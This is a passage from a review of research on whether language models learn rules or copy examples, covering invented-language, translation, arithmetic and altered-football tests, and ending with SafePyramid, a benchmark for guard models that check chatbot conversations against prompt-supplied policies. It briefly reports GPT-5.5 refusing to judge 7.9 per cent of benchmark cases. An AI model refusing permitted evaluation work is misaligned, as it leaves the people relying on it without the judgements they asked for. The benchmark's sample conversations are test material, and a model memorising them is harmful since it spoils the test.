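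The researchers then tested language models, using colour and shape words as the features and nonsense words as the labels. Because a language model may favour one feature from the start, they compared each result with a control condition in which neither feature predicted the label better. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, favoured colour. It relied on colour even more when colour predicted the label, and relied on shape more when shape did, so it was partly rule-based. A model with 7 billion parameters was less rule-based, and one with 1 billion behaved almost exactly like an exemplar learner. Chan and colleagues suggest that ordinary language contains many patterns that depend on a few features, and that only larger models learn to look for them.

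These language models date from 2022. Somewhat later ones have been tested on a task that also requires the learner to ignore irrelevant features, but its rules are far more varied.

### Rules about coloured shapes

*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) adapts an experiment in which people learned the meaning of an invented adjective, such as "wudsy". Learners saw sets of one to five objects that varied in size, colour and shape, decided which objects were wudsy, and then saw the correct answers. The models received descriptions such as "medium blue rectangle" instead of pictures, and the earlier sets stayed in the prompt with their correct labels.

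Of the 112 rules, 34 depended only on an object's own features, such as "blue or small, but not both". The other 78 were relational, such as "same shape as a yellow object". Under that rule, a blue circle is wudsy if the set also contains a yellow circle, but not if the only yellow object is a triangle. The rule applies whatever the shape is, so it is abstract in the strict sense.

In the first experiment, Loo and colleagues compared ten models with people. The table gives accuracy for some of them on the last quarter of each list, when learners had seen the most examples.

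| Learner | Rules about an object's own features (%) | Relational rules (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.7 | 73.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 96.9 | 78.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 95.3 | 75.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.7 | 69.7 |
| GPT-2 (shorter lists) | 70.3 | 70.9 |
| People | 93.2 | 79.2 |
| People (shorter lists) | 90.0 | 75.3 |

The high scores in the middle column are less informative than they look. Three sizes, three colours and three shapes make only 27 kinds of object, and each list contained about 75 objects. If every kind was equally likely, about nine in ten of the objects in the last quarter had already appeared with their labels. A learner could reuse those labels, guess the rest and score about 96 per cent without learning a rule. Over the whole list, this method would score about 83 per cent if half the guesses were right, and more if the learner guessed the more common label. GPT-4 scored 90.8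 per cent over the whole list, so it probably generalised to objects it had not seen.

Looking up objects does not work for relational rules, because the same blue circle can be wudsy in one set and not in the next. On these rules GPT-4 did only about three percentage points better than GPT-2, a much weaker 2019 model that Loo and colleagues tested on 14 sets instead of 25. People did not do much better either. The scores therefore give little reason to think these models had found the relations.

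The second experiment asked GPT-4 to state its rule before it labelled each set. For rules about an object's own features, its labels agreed with its stated rule 96.3 per cent of the time, and by the end of the list the stated rule was equivalent to the true one in 44.1 per cent of cases. For relational rules, it never stated an equivalent rule. It usually listed combinations of features that had been labelled wudsy in earlier sets. When the rule was "same color as another object", it proposed large circles, medium triangles and small circles that were not green, a rule that accounted for only 39 per cent of the labels it had seen.

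Loo and colleagues take the close agreement between rules and labels as evidence that both come from one representation. But GPT-4 wrote the rule first, so it could have applied that rule when labelling. Asking for a rule also lowered its accuracy, from 98.7 to 93.4 per cent on rules about an object's own features and from 73.7 to 68.7 per cent on relational ones. GPT-4 may therefore have used a different process when it labelled objects without first stating a rule.

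### Comparison with a Bayesian model

The researchers also compared the language models with a Bayesian model that has logical building blocks such as "and", "not" and "every". It combines these into candidate rules and judges them by

P(rule | labels) ∝ P(rule) × P(labels | rule)

P(rule) is higher for shorter rules, and P(labels | rule) is higher for rules that fit the labels. Suppose the model gives each label a 95 per cent chance of agreeing with the true rule, and initially gives "blue" ten times the probability of "blue or small". Of the first four labels, "blue" fits three and "blue or small" fits all four. The labels are 19 times as likely under the longer rule, so the model gives that rule 1.9 times the probability of "blue".

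This model found the true rule, or an equivalent, more often than GPT-4 did. It succeeded on 82.4 per cent of the rules about an object's own features and 22.7 per cent of the relational ones. It was also more accurate than people, so its higher accuracy does not necessarily make it a better description of human learning.

In the third experiment, Loo and colleagues measured how well a model predicted the proportion of people who would call each object wudsy. They fine-tuned Gemma 7B on people's answers, training it further and changing some of its weights. It then explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in people's answers on new lists and fitted them better than the Bayesian model did. When they fine-tuned it on the correct answers instead, it became more accurate but explained only 57.6 per cent of the variation. In the fourth experiment, they left 20 rules out of the fine-tuning, and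 the fit on those rules was just as good. The fit did not extend to rules about the majority or minority colour in a set, which required concepts missing from the other rules.

The close match with human learning curves thus appeared only after training on human answers. It shows that a transformer can learn such rules as people do, mistakes included, but it is much weaker evidence of what an unmodified model infers from a prompt. The relational rules in the first two experiments are better evidence of that.

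### When the test cases change

De Wynter (2025) used learning theory to address this problem in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*. The paper defines a task as learned if the learner's error rate very probably stays below a fixed limit even when new cases come from a different distribution, for example when some symbols become more common or mazes get larger. A learner that relies on fragment frequencies may fail this test because those frequencies change with the distribution.

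The study covered nine tasks and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE), and collected 1.89 million predictions from each model. Prompts contained up to 100 examples, with and without a description of the task. De Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5 per cent of the items, so a model that had truly learned a task would score 95 per cent. The table shows the five tasks on which the study also tested simpler methods. For the language models, it gives the average score under the best type of prompt.

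| Task | What the model must decide | Language models (%) | Best simple method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | Does the string contain abcabb? | 94 | 87, nearest neighbours |
| Vending machine | Is the final balance right? | 81 | 84, decision tree |
| Parity | Is the number of zeros even? | 80 | 95, small neural network |
| Stack | Do these operations turn one string into the other? | 73 | 72, nearest neighbours |
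| Reversal | Is one half the reverse of the other? | 61 | 72, nearest neighbours |

The models essentially solved pattern matching, which only requires finding a fragment. They did worst on reversal, which, like a biconditional grammar, depends on a relation between distant positions. GPT-4o reached 77 per cent on reversal with its best prompt, but Mixtral and Phi-3.5 stayed close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This suggests that the models find fragments more easily than they infer relations, but the tasks also used different symbols, some of which the models may have split into awkward tokens.

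Nearest neighbours, a pure exemplar method, labels a new string by the stored strings most similar to it. It has no rule for reversal, yet it scored 72 per cent, so the strings must have contained surface clues. The comparison is also uneven, because the simple methods trained on 2,000 examples. All the simple methods except the one for parity became less accurate when the distribution changed.

The language models declined too. The decline was steepest with chain-of-thought prompts, which ask a model to write intermediate steps. These prompts had given the best results on four of the nine tasks, but steps that work for the examples may not work for other kinds of cases. The average decline was small, and it varied too much between models and tasks to predict reliably for any one policy.

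When a prompt contained many examples, they mattered more than the instructions. De Wynter replaced the task description with random words, and the models did badly with few examples but came close to their usual accuracy as more were added. Average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples, far more than most people would put in a policy. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a real but fragile form of learning, which relies on regularities in the prompt. The study tested four older models, each answering in a single call. It excluded models with built-in reasoning, which de Wynter expected to do better, and today's strongest models are of that kind.

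### Patterns made of patterns

A policy often contains rules about rules, such as an exception that applies only when another exception does not. Repetition patterns are a simple laboratory version of this. Kovács and Endress (2014), in *Hierarchical Processing in Seven-Month-Old Infants*, built sentences from three-syllable words, with one pattern inside the words and another across them. In "dubaba lomomo zavuza", the words follow ABB, ABB and ABA. The first two words share a pattern and the third has a different one, so the sentence follows AAB. To recognise this, a learner has to treat each word's pattern as a symbol in a larger pattern.

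The researchers reported that seven-month-olds seemed to learn such structures, though later failures to replicate the simpler ABA and ABB results are a reason for caution. According to the title of a paper by Lukas Thoma and colleagues, language models can process artificial grammars at abstract levels "but only non-hierarchically". Košmrlj, Thoma and Mueller (2025), in *Artificial Grammar Learning*, cite that work and describe a planned experiment in which about 60 adults will produce new patterns rather than only judge them. In their pilot data, people outperformed language models.

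Other evidence shows that models do treat hierarchical structure as special when it resembles that of natural language. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller, 2025) compared grammars built on phrases with grammars built on fixed word positions. Models behaved differently on the two, and ablations confirmed that different components were responsible. The components for hierarchical grammars were active even when the words were meaningless. This is compatible with the findings of Thoma and colleagues, because a model can have components for the phrase structure it met throughout training and still fail to detect an unfamiliar hierarchy of repetitions.

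### Rules and analogies in the weights

The small transformers that Chan and colleagues trained used rules for information stored in their weights and exemplars for information in the prompt, but this division does not hold in general. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, studied how GPT-J, an open language model, turns adjectives into nouns. English uses -ity for some ("available", "availability") and -ness for others ("selfish", "selfishness"). GPT-J learned this from training text that the researchers could search.

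They invented 50 adjectives with each of four endings, and compared GPT-J's choices with those of a rule model and of the generalised context model, the exemplar model described earlier. Both models learned from the same word pairs in the training text. The table shows how often each model matched GPT-J's choices when that model counted every occurrence of a word.

| Ending of the invented adjective | Rule model (%) | Exemplar model (%) |
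|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| -ish | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| -ive | 66.2 | 68.8 |
| -ous | 61.3 | 70.3 |

Both models make the same predictions for the regular endings, so those cases can't distinguish between them. The exemplar model did better on the two variable endings, but its advantage was statistically reliable only for -ous. The models differed on the invented adjective "pepulative", for example. The rule model predicted -ity because that ending is usual after -tive. GPT-J and the exemplar model produced -ness, apparently influenced by "manipulativeness", which was far more common in the training text than "manipulativity".

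Hofmann and colleagues also found that GPT-J was more confident about nouns that appeared often in its training data, even when their endings were perfectly regular. They argue that frequency would not matter if the model were applying a rule, and conclude that it uses analogy throughout. The frequency effect shows that GPT-J stored individual words, but a model could store common words and still apply a rule to new ones. The results for invented adjectives are therefore more direct evidence.

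The small transformers may have behaved differently because of what they had to learn. One feature always predicted the label in their training data, while English word endings have many exceptions. The order of learning may also matter. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) used an invented grammar with broad categories divided into narrower ones, and concluded that transformers generalise from the most abstract patterns. A model can therefore begin with broad categories and later store many particular cases.

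Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, gave people and models the same facts to learn, and compared learning in the weights with learning in the prompt. The facts ranked five famous Americans by imaginary skill at chess. Learners saw statements only about neighbours in the ranking, always with the two names in the same order, and then judged every pair in both orders.

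Three language models with about 70 billion parameters were fine-tuned on statements about neighbours in a ranking of people. They learned the statements perfectly, but did no better than chance when the order of the names was reversed. They did better when the statements were in the prompt, but their conclusions about people who were not neighbours still depended on whether the ranking placed Einstein above Elvis Presley, as one might expect, or below him. Human participants showed no reliable effect of this kind. The same problem could affect a model given examples of a shop's unusual policy, if they conflict with what the model has learned about shops.

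The most accurate people reported that they had kept the whole ranking in mind, although nobody had told them to construct one. The others had remembered separate statements. Models given the statements in the prompt matched this less accurate group, and matched the more accurate group only when Han and McClelland put a ranking into the prompt.

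## What models do with a rule stated in words

When a prompt states a policy in words, for example by spelling out Han and McClelland's ranking, the model doesn't have to infer the policy. If the prompt also contains no examples, the model has no solved cases to copy. It can still go wrong by reacting to words that the policy and the request share, or by doing what most policies in its training data required.

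Testing a model on an odd policy distinguishes these mistakes from following the rule. Suppose the shop refunds only final-sale items.

| Item the customer wants to return | Stated rule | Matching the words "final sale" | Habit from ordinary policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A final-sale raincoat | Refund | Refund | Refuse |
| An ordinary raincoat, delivered last week | Refuse | Refuse | Refund |
| An ordinary kettle, delivered last week to replace a faulty final-sale one | Refuse | Refund | Refund |

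Only an assistant that applies the stated rule gets all three right. Several research groups have tested models this way, using rules strange enough that a model answering from habit would be wrong.

### Letter pairs that a model sees but should not use

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, asked language models to write in invented languages described in the prompt. A "stochastic parrot" is a system that strings words together by statistical pattern without regard to meaning. The researchers tested GPT-4o, OLMo 2 32B, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3-32B, counting Qwen as two models because they ran it with and without written reasoning. Llama was a base model, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. For each rule, the researchers collected 50 outputs per model, using up to three wordings of the prompt.

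In one language, all words consisted of letter pairs that are rare in English, such as QJ and VX, sometimes with vowels. The prompt listed more than 60 such pairs and asked for a 20-sentence story. A model might use the pairs merely because it had just read them, so a control prompt gave the same list and explained that someone could build a language from it, but asked for a story in English. A third prompt asked for an ordinary story and had no list. The table shows the listed pairs as a percentage of all letter pairs in the median output.

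| Model | No list | List shown, English requested | List shown, new language requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0.2 | 56.6 |
| OLMo 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 0 | 2.1 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3 without reasoning (unedited) | 0 | 4.2 | 39.6 |
| Llama 3 base model (unedited) | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

For the first three rows, the researchers removed material outside the story from the outputs before measuring them. Without this step, the last figure for Qwen with reasoning was only 7.6 per cent, because the output also included its reasoning in English.

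Even a model that followed the rule perfectly would score below 100 per cent. Joining VF and PX makes VFPX, which also contains the unlisted pair FP, so a word built from two listed pairs scores about 67 per cent. A word built from three scores about 60 per cent. The three cleaned results are close to what a model would score if it always followed the rule.

Showing the list had some effect on every model. All 50 control stories from Qwen with reasoning contained a higher share of listed pairs than any of its ordinary stories. But in the first four rows, this effect was small compared with that of asking for the new language. For Llama, by contrast, asking for the new language made no reliable difference beyond showing the list, though it used slightly more listed pairs than in its ordinary stories.

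Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that exposure to the pairs cannot explain the stories, and they are right about four of the five models. But the control prompt ended by asking for a story in English, so a model could have passed by responding only to that request. A stricter control would end both prompts with the same request and change only whether the listed pairs were required or forbidden. The rule is also a poor test of abstraction, because a model obeys it by copying fragments from the prompt.

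### Rules about relations between words

Another pair of prompts tested a rule that models cannot follow by copying. Both prompts told the models to write English with an extra, irrelevant verb beside every normal one, and to mark the extra verb with the ending -qw. The second prompt added that the two verbs should be unrelated and that the extra one should feel random. With this addition, all five models chose verb pairs that were less similar in meaning. The added rule is abstract in the strict sense because it concerns a relation between two verbs. The models also marked fewer verbs correctly with the second prompt, so following one part of the instruction more closely may have made another part harder.

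The most demanding prompts asked for translations. The first had two sentences to translate from one invented language into another. The source language used the ending -qw for the past tense, while the target language used -jx for the past and -qw for the future. "Spoke" was gjyqazkqw in the source and gjyqazkjx in the target, so a model that copied the source word would have changed the tense from past to future. The word order also changed, and "Mary's mother" became pxmqiMary, or "she-before-Mary".

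All five models' outputs were closer to the correct answer than random strings were. This is weak evidence, because the correct answer includes "Mary" and the stems of both verbs, which all appear in the prompt. Copying parts of the source sentence would beat a random string. Zimmerman and colleagues describe their prompts as having no sample output, but this one gave vfmqimqiJohn as the target-language phrase for "John's grandfather". A model could have formed pxmqiMary by analogy, replacing "he" with "she" and "John" with "Mary" and removing one "before".

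In the second translation task, the prompt spelled out every number as a word, but the answer had to be written in digits and punctuation marks. A pronoun was 3, the female marker was 5 and the possessive marker for pronouns was 4, so "her" was 354. Other words used 6 for possession, and 5 also marked the past tense. "Her mother's cat was happy" was translated as 354075608095!-, where 0 stands for a space and the exclamation mark for a happy feeling.

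The researchers scored similarity to the correct answer from 0 to 1, based on shared runs of characters. Qwen with reasoning had a median of 0.65 and produced some perfect translations. GPT-4o came next with 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0. The researchers searched eight large collections of training text and did not find the answer, nor was it a likely continuation of the prompt based on that text.

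Copied fragments or habit cannot easily explain a perfect answer to this task, because the model had to combine about 17 instructions, including two different markers for possession and one marker with two meanings. A perfect answer is therefore good evidence that at least one model can apply a set of stated rules to produce something new, which is all the researchers set out to show. But each translation rule came with only one passage, so the 50 outputs cannot show how well the model would translate other sentences. The strong result also depended on written reasoning, without which the same Qwen model did no better than GPT-4o.

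### A language from a grammar book

The rules in these prompts fit into a paragraph. In Machine Translation from One Book, a test introduced by Garrett Tanzer and colleagues in 2023, a model receives a 500-page grammar of Kalamang in its prompt and has to translate between Kalamang and English. Kalamang is a language of Indonesian Papua with almost no written texts, so models are unlikely to have learned it in training. The models of the time could translate to some extent, but not as well as a person who didn't speak Kalamang and had studied the same materials.

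A grammar book contains both explanations and translated example sentences, and a model might learn from either. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested these separately by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, the whole book, only its translated sentences and word pairs, or only the remaining explanations. They scored 100 translations with chrF++, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation in runs of characters and words. A perfect match scores 100.

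| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English | Length (thousand tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 | 0 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 | 99.6 |
| Translated sentences and word pairs | 30.8 | 34.7 | 18.3 |
| Explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 | 81.3 |
| Word list from another source | 29.1 | 27.9 | 9.0 |

The translated material alone provided about 85 per cent of the book's benefit for translation into Kalamang and all of it for translation into English. Formatting the sentences more cleanly and adding word-by-word glosses reduced the whole book's lead in translation into Kalamang from 3.6 points to 0.7.

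The explanations helped too, when they were all the model had, but they also mention Kalamang words, so this doesn't show that the model applied the grammar. A plain word list did better with about a ninth of the text. Aycock and colleagues found that they could predict the score for each kind of prompt from how many of the test sentences' words it contained, and that the explanations added no significant benefit beyond this.

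The book was even less useful for Guarani, a language that models have seen in training. Translating into Guarani, Gemini scored 26.6 with no material, 25.8 with the book's translated sentences, 22.2 with the whole book and 19.3 with the explanations alone. The differences were small for Nepali.

These scores, however, are not very sensitive to grammar. A translation with the right words in the wrong order still shares most of its characters with the reference, so a model could apply a word-order rule correctly and gain little. Aycock and colleagues therefore asked Gemini to tell real Kalamang sentences from versions with the words rearranged. Prompts with only the translated sentences again did at least as well as prompts with the whole book. The best prompt combined the sentences with a standardised summary of the language's features, such as its word order. It beat the sentences alone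 by up to 3 per cent, so Gemini could evidently make some use of grammar stated in a compact form.

Later work with real languages had similar results. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) describes an experiment in which Hus and Anastasopoulos tested GPT-4 Turbo on 16 languages. In all but three cases, the model translated better when the prompt contained only a dictionary and the book's translated sentences than when it also contained the rest of the book. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which adding grammatical information did not improve translation, and asking the model to reason step by step made it worse.

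### A grammar without examples

A linguist's grammar is a difficult test of rule-following because it is long and written for specialists. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, replaced it with a complete set of formal rules, each describing the same kind of phrase in two languages. A rule for verb phrases might put the verb before its object in English and after it in Japanese. Combined with dictionary entries, this rule turns "open the box" into "hako wo akemasu".

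The researchers generated such grammars for pairs of invented languages. The grammars had between 25 and almost 10,000 rules, and in the larger ones most rules were dictionary entries. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5 models and Google's smaller Gemma 3 models a grammar and a sentence to translate, with no sample translations. Each grammar determines the right answer, so they counted only exact matches as correct.

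GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were almost perfect on the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. This is clear evidence that models can apply stated rules without examples, contrary to what the Kalamang results suggested. Both models' accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew. It also declined as sentences got longer, noticeably above 20 words.

The target language's word order made almost no difference to GPT-5's accuracy. GPT-5 did as well with object-first, subject-last order, which fewer than 1 per cent of the world's languages use, as with English order. If it had relied on familiar word orders, it should have made more mistakes with the rare one. The reordering rules concern roles such as subject and object, so they too are abstract in the strict sense.

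GPT-5's most common errors were choosing the wrong word from the target language, leaving source words untranslated and omitting words. It did best when the target language used Latin letters, worse with Cyrillic and worse still with Hebrew. When the Hebrew words included vowel marks, it never produced an exact match, although the grammar was otherwise the same. Petty and colleagues suggest that models have difficulty producing sequences of tokens unlike those in their training data, even when the prompt contains the exact words they need.

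A model can therefore apply an abstract rule correctly and still fail on the items the rule refers to. These results suggest that if the shop's policy had a few general conditions but set different terms for each of several thousand products, the assistant would be more likely to look up the wrong product than to misapply the conditions. Petty and colleagues expect real translation to be harder than their task, because natural languages are ambiguous and their words rarely correspond one to one. Most policies are also ambiguous in places, which may make them harder to apply than the rules in this task.

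### Addition by cases and by rules

An older experiment suggests why it helps to write a rule out while applying it. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models add numbers by applying a rule or by recalling similar sums. They fine-tuned small models that were already old, mainly GPT-2, on arithmetic, so the examples were in the training data rather than the prompt.

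The models learned to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. When the researchers chose the test sums at random, the models got every one right. This result fits both explanations, because each test sum had close neighbours in the training data. The researchers then removed a whole block of sums from training, such as the 441 sums, out of 10,000, in which both numbers were from 40 to 60. Every individual number still appeared in other sums, so a model that had learned to add should not have been affected. Accuracy inside the block fell sharply. The researchers call this drop a hole, and it moved or changed size when they moved or resized the block.

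We would expect this of an exemplar learner, because it has no close neighbours to compare with a sum in the middle of the block. Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in four other arithmetic tasks, and it persisted when the models wrote out intermediate steps.

They then put the rules of column addition into the prompt and trained models to recite and apply the relevant rule at each step. After training on numbers of up to five digits, the models added numbers of up to 12 digits with more than 95 per cent accuracy. This was over 40 per cent higher than for models trained to write out steps without reciting the rules, so writing more text cannot explain the whole improvement. In some cases, 100 training examples were enough.

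A model that recites the rule still relies on memory. To add 42 and 57 by columns, it has to know that 2 + 7 and 4 + 5 both equal 9. But there are only 100 such single-digit sums, few enough to memorise, unlike the sums of all pairs of 12-digit numbers. The written rule breaks an unfamiliar problem into familiar ones, and the reasoning that Qwen wrote before its translations may have helped for the same reason. However, the models that recited rules had been trained to do so, so the experiment does not show that adding a rule to the prompt would have been enough.

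### Penalty shootouts with altered rules

A stated rule can also contradict what a model has learned about the world. Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026), in *Absurd World*, tested this with simple football shootouts. Each prompt gave the rules and the results of ten shots, five by each side, and the model had to name the winner or declare a draw. Under the ordinary rules, hitting the net earns a point and the higher score wins. In the altered versions, the researchers awarded points for misses, gave victory to the lower score, replaced points with ice creams or cars, or had players shoot a net at a ball.

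Fourteen models were each tested on 100 games for each set of rules and asked to show their reasoning. Two were reasoning models, like o3-mini. The table gives the percentage correct for seven of them. For the last two columns, the prompt also contained three solved games under the same rules.

| Model | Hits score | Misses score | Hits score, with examples | Misses score, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
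| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 100 | 100 | 98 | 88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100 | 96 | 97 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100 | 99 | 92 | 86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99 | 91 | 92 | 74 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 94 | 89 | 83 | 67 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 81 | 48 | 37 | 7 |

With no examples, both reasoning models were right every time under all seven sets of rules. Most of the other models followed the altered rules nearly as well as the ordinary ones, and only a few had serious trouble. The models tested are not the newest, so the weak scores may not be typical of current ones.

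A model that ignored the altered rule and counted hits would name the wrong winner in every game except a draw. Draws make up 252 of the 1,024 possible combinations of hits and misses, so this model would be right about 25 per cent of the time if every shot were equally likely to hit or miss. Gemma 2's 48 per cent is well above that, which suggests it applied the altered rule in some games. It also made mistakes in 19 per cent of the ordinary games, so some of its errors under the altered rule were probably miscounts.

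Albright and colleagues present their test as a way to find out whether models follow the stated rules or rely on knowledge of the real world, but the overall scores cannot fully separate the two. They found that models were less certain when they were wrong, but acknowledged that this does not establish a bias towards the ordinary rules. They could check for one by counting how many wrong answers would have been right under those rules. A model that miscounts should sometimes wrongly declare a draw, while one that applies the ordinary rules should consistently name the loser under the stated rules as the winner.

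Contradicting everyday knowledge also wasn't enough to make a rule hard to follow. Among models without special reasoning training, giving victory to the lowest score lowered average accuracy less than awarding points for misses, though the two rules are equally strange. This may be because a model has to reverse the usual rule only once when it compares final scores, but for each of the ten shots when misses earn points.

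### Rules with examples beside them

The solved games in these prompts agreed with the stated rule, yet they made most models less accurate. Average accuracy across all 14 models and seven sets of rules fell from 94.6 to 81.8 per cent. Albright and colleagues suggest that examples can interfere with following a rule.

Part of the decline may come from the choice of questions. The prompts with examples used only questions from the half that the fewest models had answered correctly. But difficulty does not easily explain the result for DeepSeek R1, which had made no mistakes on questions of all kinds before the examples were added, then fell to 88 per cent when misses scored. The examples also lowered the average by 11.8 points under the ordinary rules, almost as much as the 12.9 points when misses scored. They therefore seem to have disrupted the models' work in general, perhaps through the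 question-and-answer format, rather than specifically pushing models back towards ordinary football. A fairer comparison would use the same questions with and without examples.

These results do not show whether models follow a rule or its examples when the two disagree. De Wynter's finding that enough examples can make up for instructions replaced with random words does not show this either, because random words do not contradict the examples. The invented translations come closer to a conflict, because copying -qw from the source sentence would break the stated rule about tense. But the prompt also explained that the ending had different meanings in the two languages, so a careful reader would see no contradiction.

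The shop could easily create a real conflict, for example by shortening its returns period from 60 days to 30 but leaving old worked examples in the prompt. To measure the effect of the old examples, an experimenter could state that the 30-day rule takes priority, include one, two, four or more of them, and ask about returns requested after 45 days.

The shootout results suggest that this experiment needs a control, because even examples that agree with a rule can lower accuracy. Suppose a model correctly refuses 95 per cent of the 45-day requests with only the rule, 85 per cent with four examples that agree with the rule added, and 60 per cent with four that contradict it instead. The contradictory examples lower its accuracy by 35 points, but only 25 of those points are due to the conflict. The experimenter would have to repeat the comparison for each model and number of examples, since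 a model that follows the rule despite two old examples might abandon it after twenty.

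## Safety policies and social norms supplied in the prompt

The shop can give its returns policy to two models. The assistant has to follow the policy while it talks to customers and issues refunds. A guard model reads the assistant's conversations and reports any violations. If the policy forbids the assistant from promising a refund before it has checked the delivery date, the assistant has to make the check at the right moment, without knowing what the customer will say next. The guard only has to determine whether the check came first, and it can read the whole conversation before it answers. A model might do one of these jobs well and the other badly, so the two jobs need separate tests.

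Many guard models sort text into categories, such as violence or fraud, that their developers fixed before training. A company whose rules don't fit those categories needs a guard that can apply a policy given in its prompt. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models apply such policies.

### One conversation and three policies

SafePyramid contains 1,000 invented conversations between a user and a chatbot, in ten areas such as privacy, fraud and academic integrity. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty. For each of the 3,000 policies, the model has to list exactly the rules the chatbot broke.

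In one conversation, a start-up founder wants to store voice recordings from people's homes without asking for consent each time. The chatbot keeps recommending a lawyer, but it also names cloud services, outlines a database and writes a few lines of code. The simplest policy for this conversation has 17 rules, and the model can check each one separately. Nine are decisive rules, which the conversation contains enough evidence to settle. For example, the chatbot broke a rule against writing code to store recordings without consent. The other eight are distractor rules, which share the conversation's topic but are not triggered by anything in it. One forbids explaining how to re-identify people from anonymised voice data. The chatbot discusses anonymising voice data, so a model that only matched topics would wrongly list this rule.

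The next policy keeps those 17 rules and adds 13 that change how they apply. One exception lifts the ban on describing a database if the user says a boss is pushing for it, but the chatbot must then warn that such claims of authority need independent legal verification. The founder mentions a boss and the chatbot did not give the full warning, so the correct list drops the database rule and adds the exception. Conditional rules instead tighten the requirements. Under one of them, code is normally acceptable if the chatbot also recommends a professional, but if the user cites a tight deadline, the chatbot must also warn about legal penalties.

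The hardest policy places the case under an invented regulatory framework, the "Operational Guidance Containment Protocol". The framework defines terms such as "Deployment-Ready Material", meaning advice someone could use to build a system without much further work. The model has to learn these definitions before it can apply the policy's 32 rules.

| | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Fictional framework |
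|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of rules | 16.1 | 28.7 | 33.0 |
| Average number of rules broken | 5.5 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Average length of policy and conversation (tokens) | 1,600 | 2,800 | 4,300 |
| GPT-5.5, exact list (%) | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, exact list (%) | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5.5, near match (%) | 84.8 | 74.6 | 44.5 |

Of the ten general models that Zhang and colleagues tested, GPT-5.5 had the best average on a combination of exact and looser scores. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. In a typical case, a near match allows one missed rule and one false alarm. The percentages exclude cases that a model refused to judge, and GPT-5.5 refused 7.9 per cent of cases.

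### How many rules the model gets wrong

One mistake makes a whole list wrong, so longer policies lower the exact score even if the model judges each rule equally well. A model that gets 96.2 per cent of rules right, independently of each other, would produce a perfect list 54 per cent of the time with 16.1 rules, 33 per cent with 28.7 rules and 28 per cent with 33 rules. The additional rules could account for all of GPT-5.5's decline from 54.0 to 35.3 per cent, but not for the fall to 12.9 per cent.

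The researchers' count of individual errors supports this, implying that GPT-5.5 misjudged about 4 per cent of rules in both of the simpler kinds of policy and between 6 and 9 per cent under the fictional frameworks. Exceptions can still be difficult. They were the largest source of errors for most models when policies contained them, and the average error rate also includes many rules that are easy to dismiss.

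Some of the errors may lie in the answer key. Three language models voted on each label, and human experts agreed with them more than 90 per cent of the time in the samples they reviewed. In the start-up conversation, the chatbot said that "authority claims like that need verification", but the key marks the warning as missing, apparently because the chatbot did not say that the verification had to be legal and independent. A careful person might disagree with that label and so fail the whole case. Zhang and colleagues did not test people on the task, so nobody knows what score an expert would get.

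### Judging one rule at a time

The researchers also tested guard models built to accept new policies. Two were versions of GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which OpenAI presented as a research preview in October 2025. These can list the rules that were broken. Other guard models, including DynaGuard, give only an overall verdict or score, so the researchers asked them about one rule at a time and assembled the lists themselves. For comparison, they did the same with GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard. The table shows the percentage of lists that were exactly right.

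| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Fictional framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, whole policy | 36.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, one rule at a time | 37.5 | 28.4 | 5.2 |
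| FlexGuard-Qwen3-8B, one rule at a time | 26.7 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| DynaGuard-8B, one rule at a time | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

When the policy contained exceptions, the larger GPT-OSS-Safeguard model almost never produced a correct list from the whole policy, but it did so 42.3 per cent of the time when it judged one rule at a time. It could evidently apply many exceptions that it failed to handle in a full policy. However, the researchers had organised the relevant parts of the policy for each question, so the model did not have to work out which exceptions affected which rule. The gain therefore reflects both the smaller question and this help.

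GPT-5.5 improved only on policies with exceptions and did worse on independent rules. The method made no useful difference under the fictional frameworks, so finding the relevant rules was probably not the model's main difficulty there.

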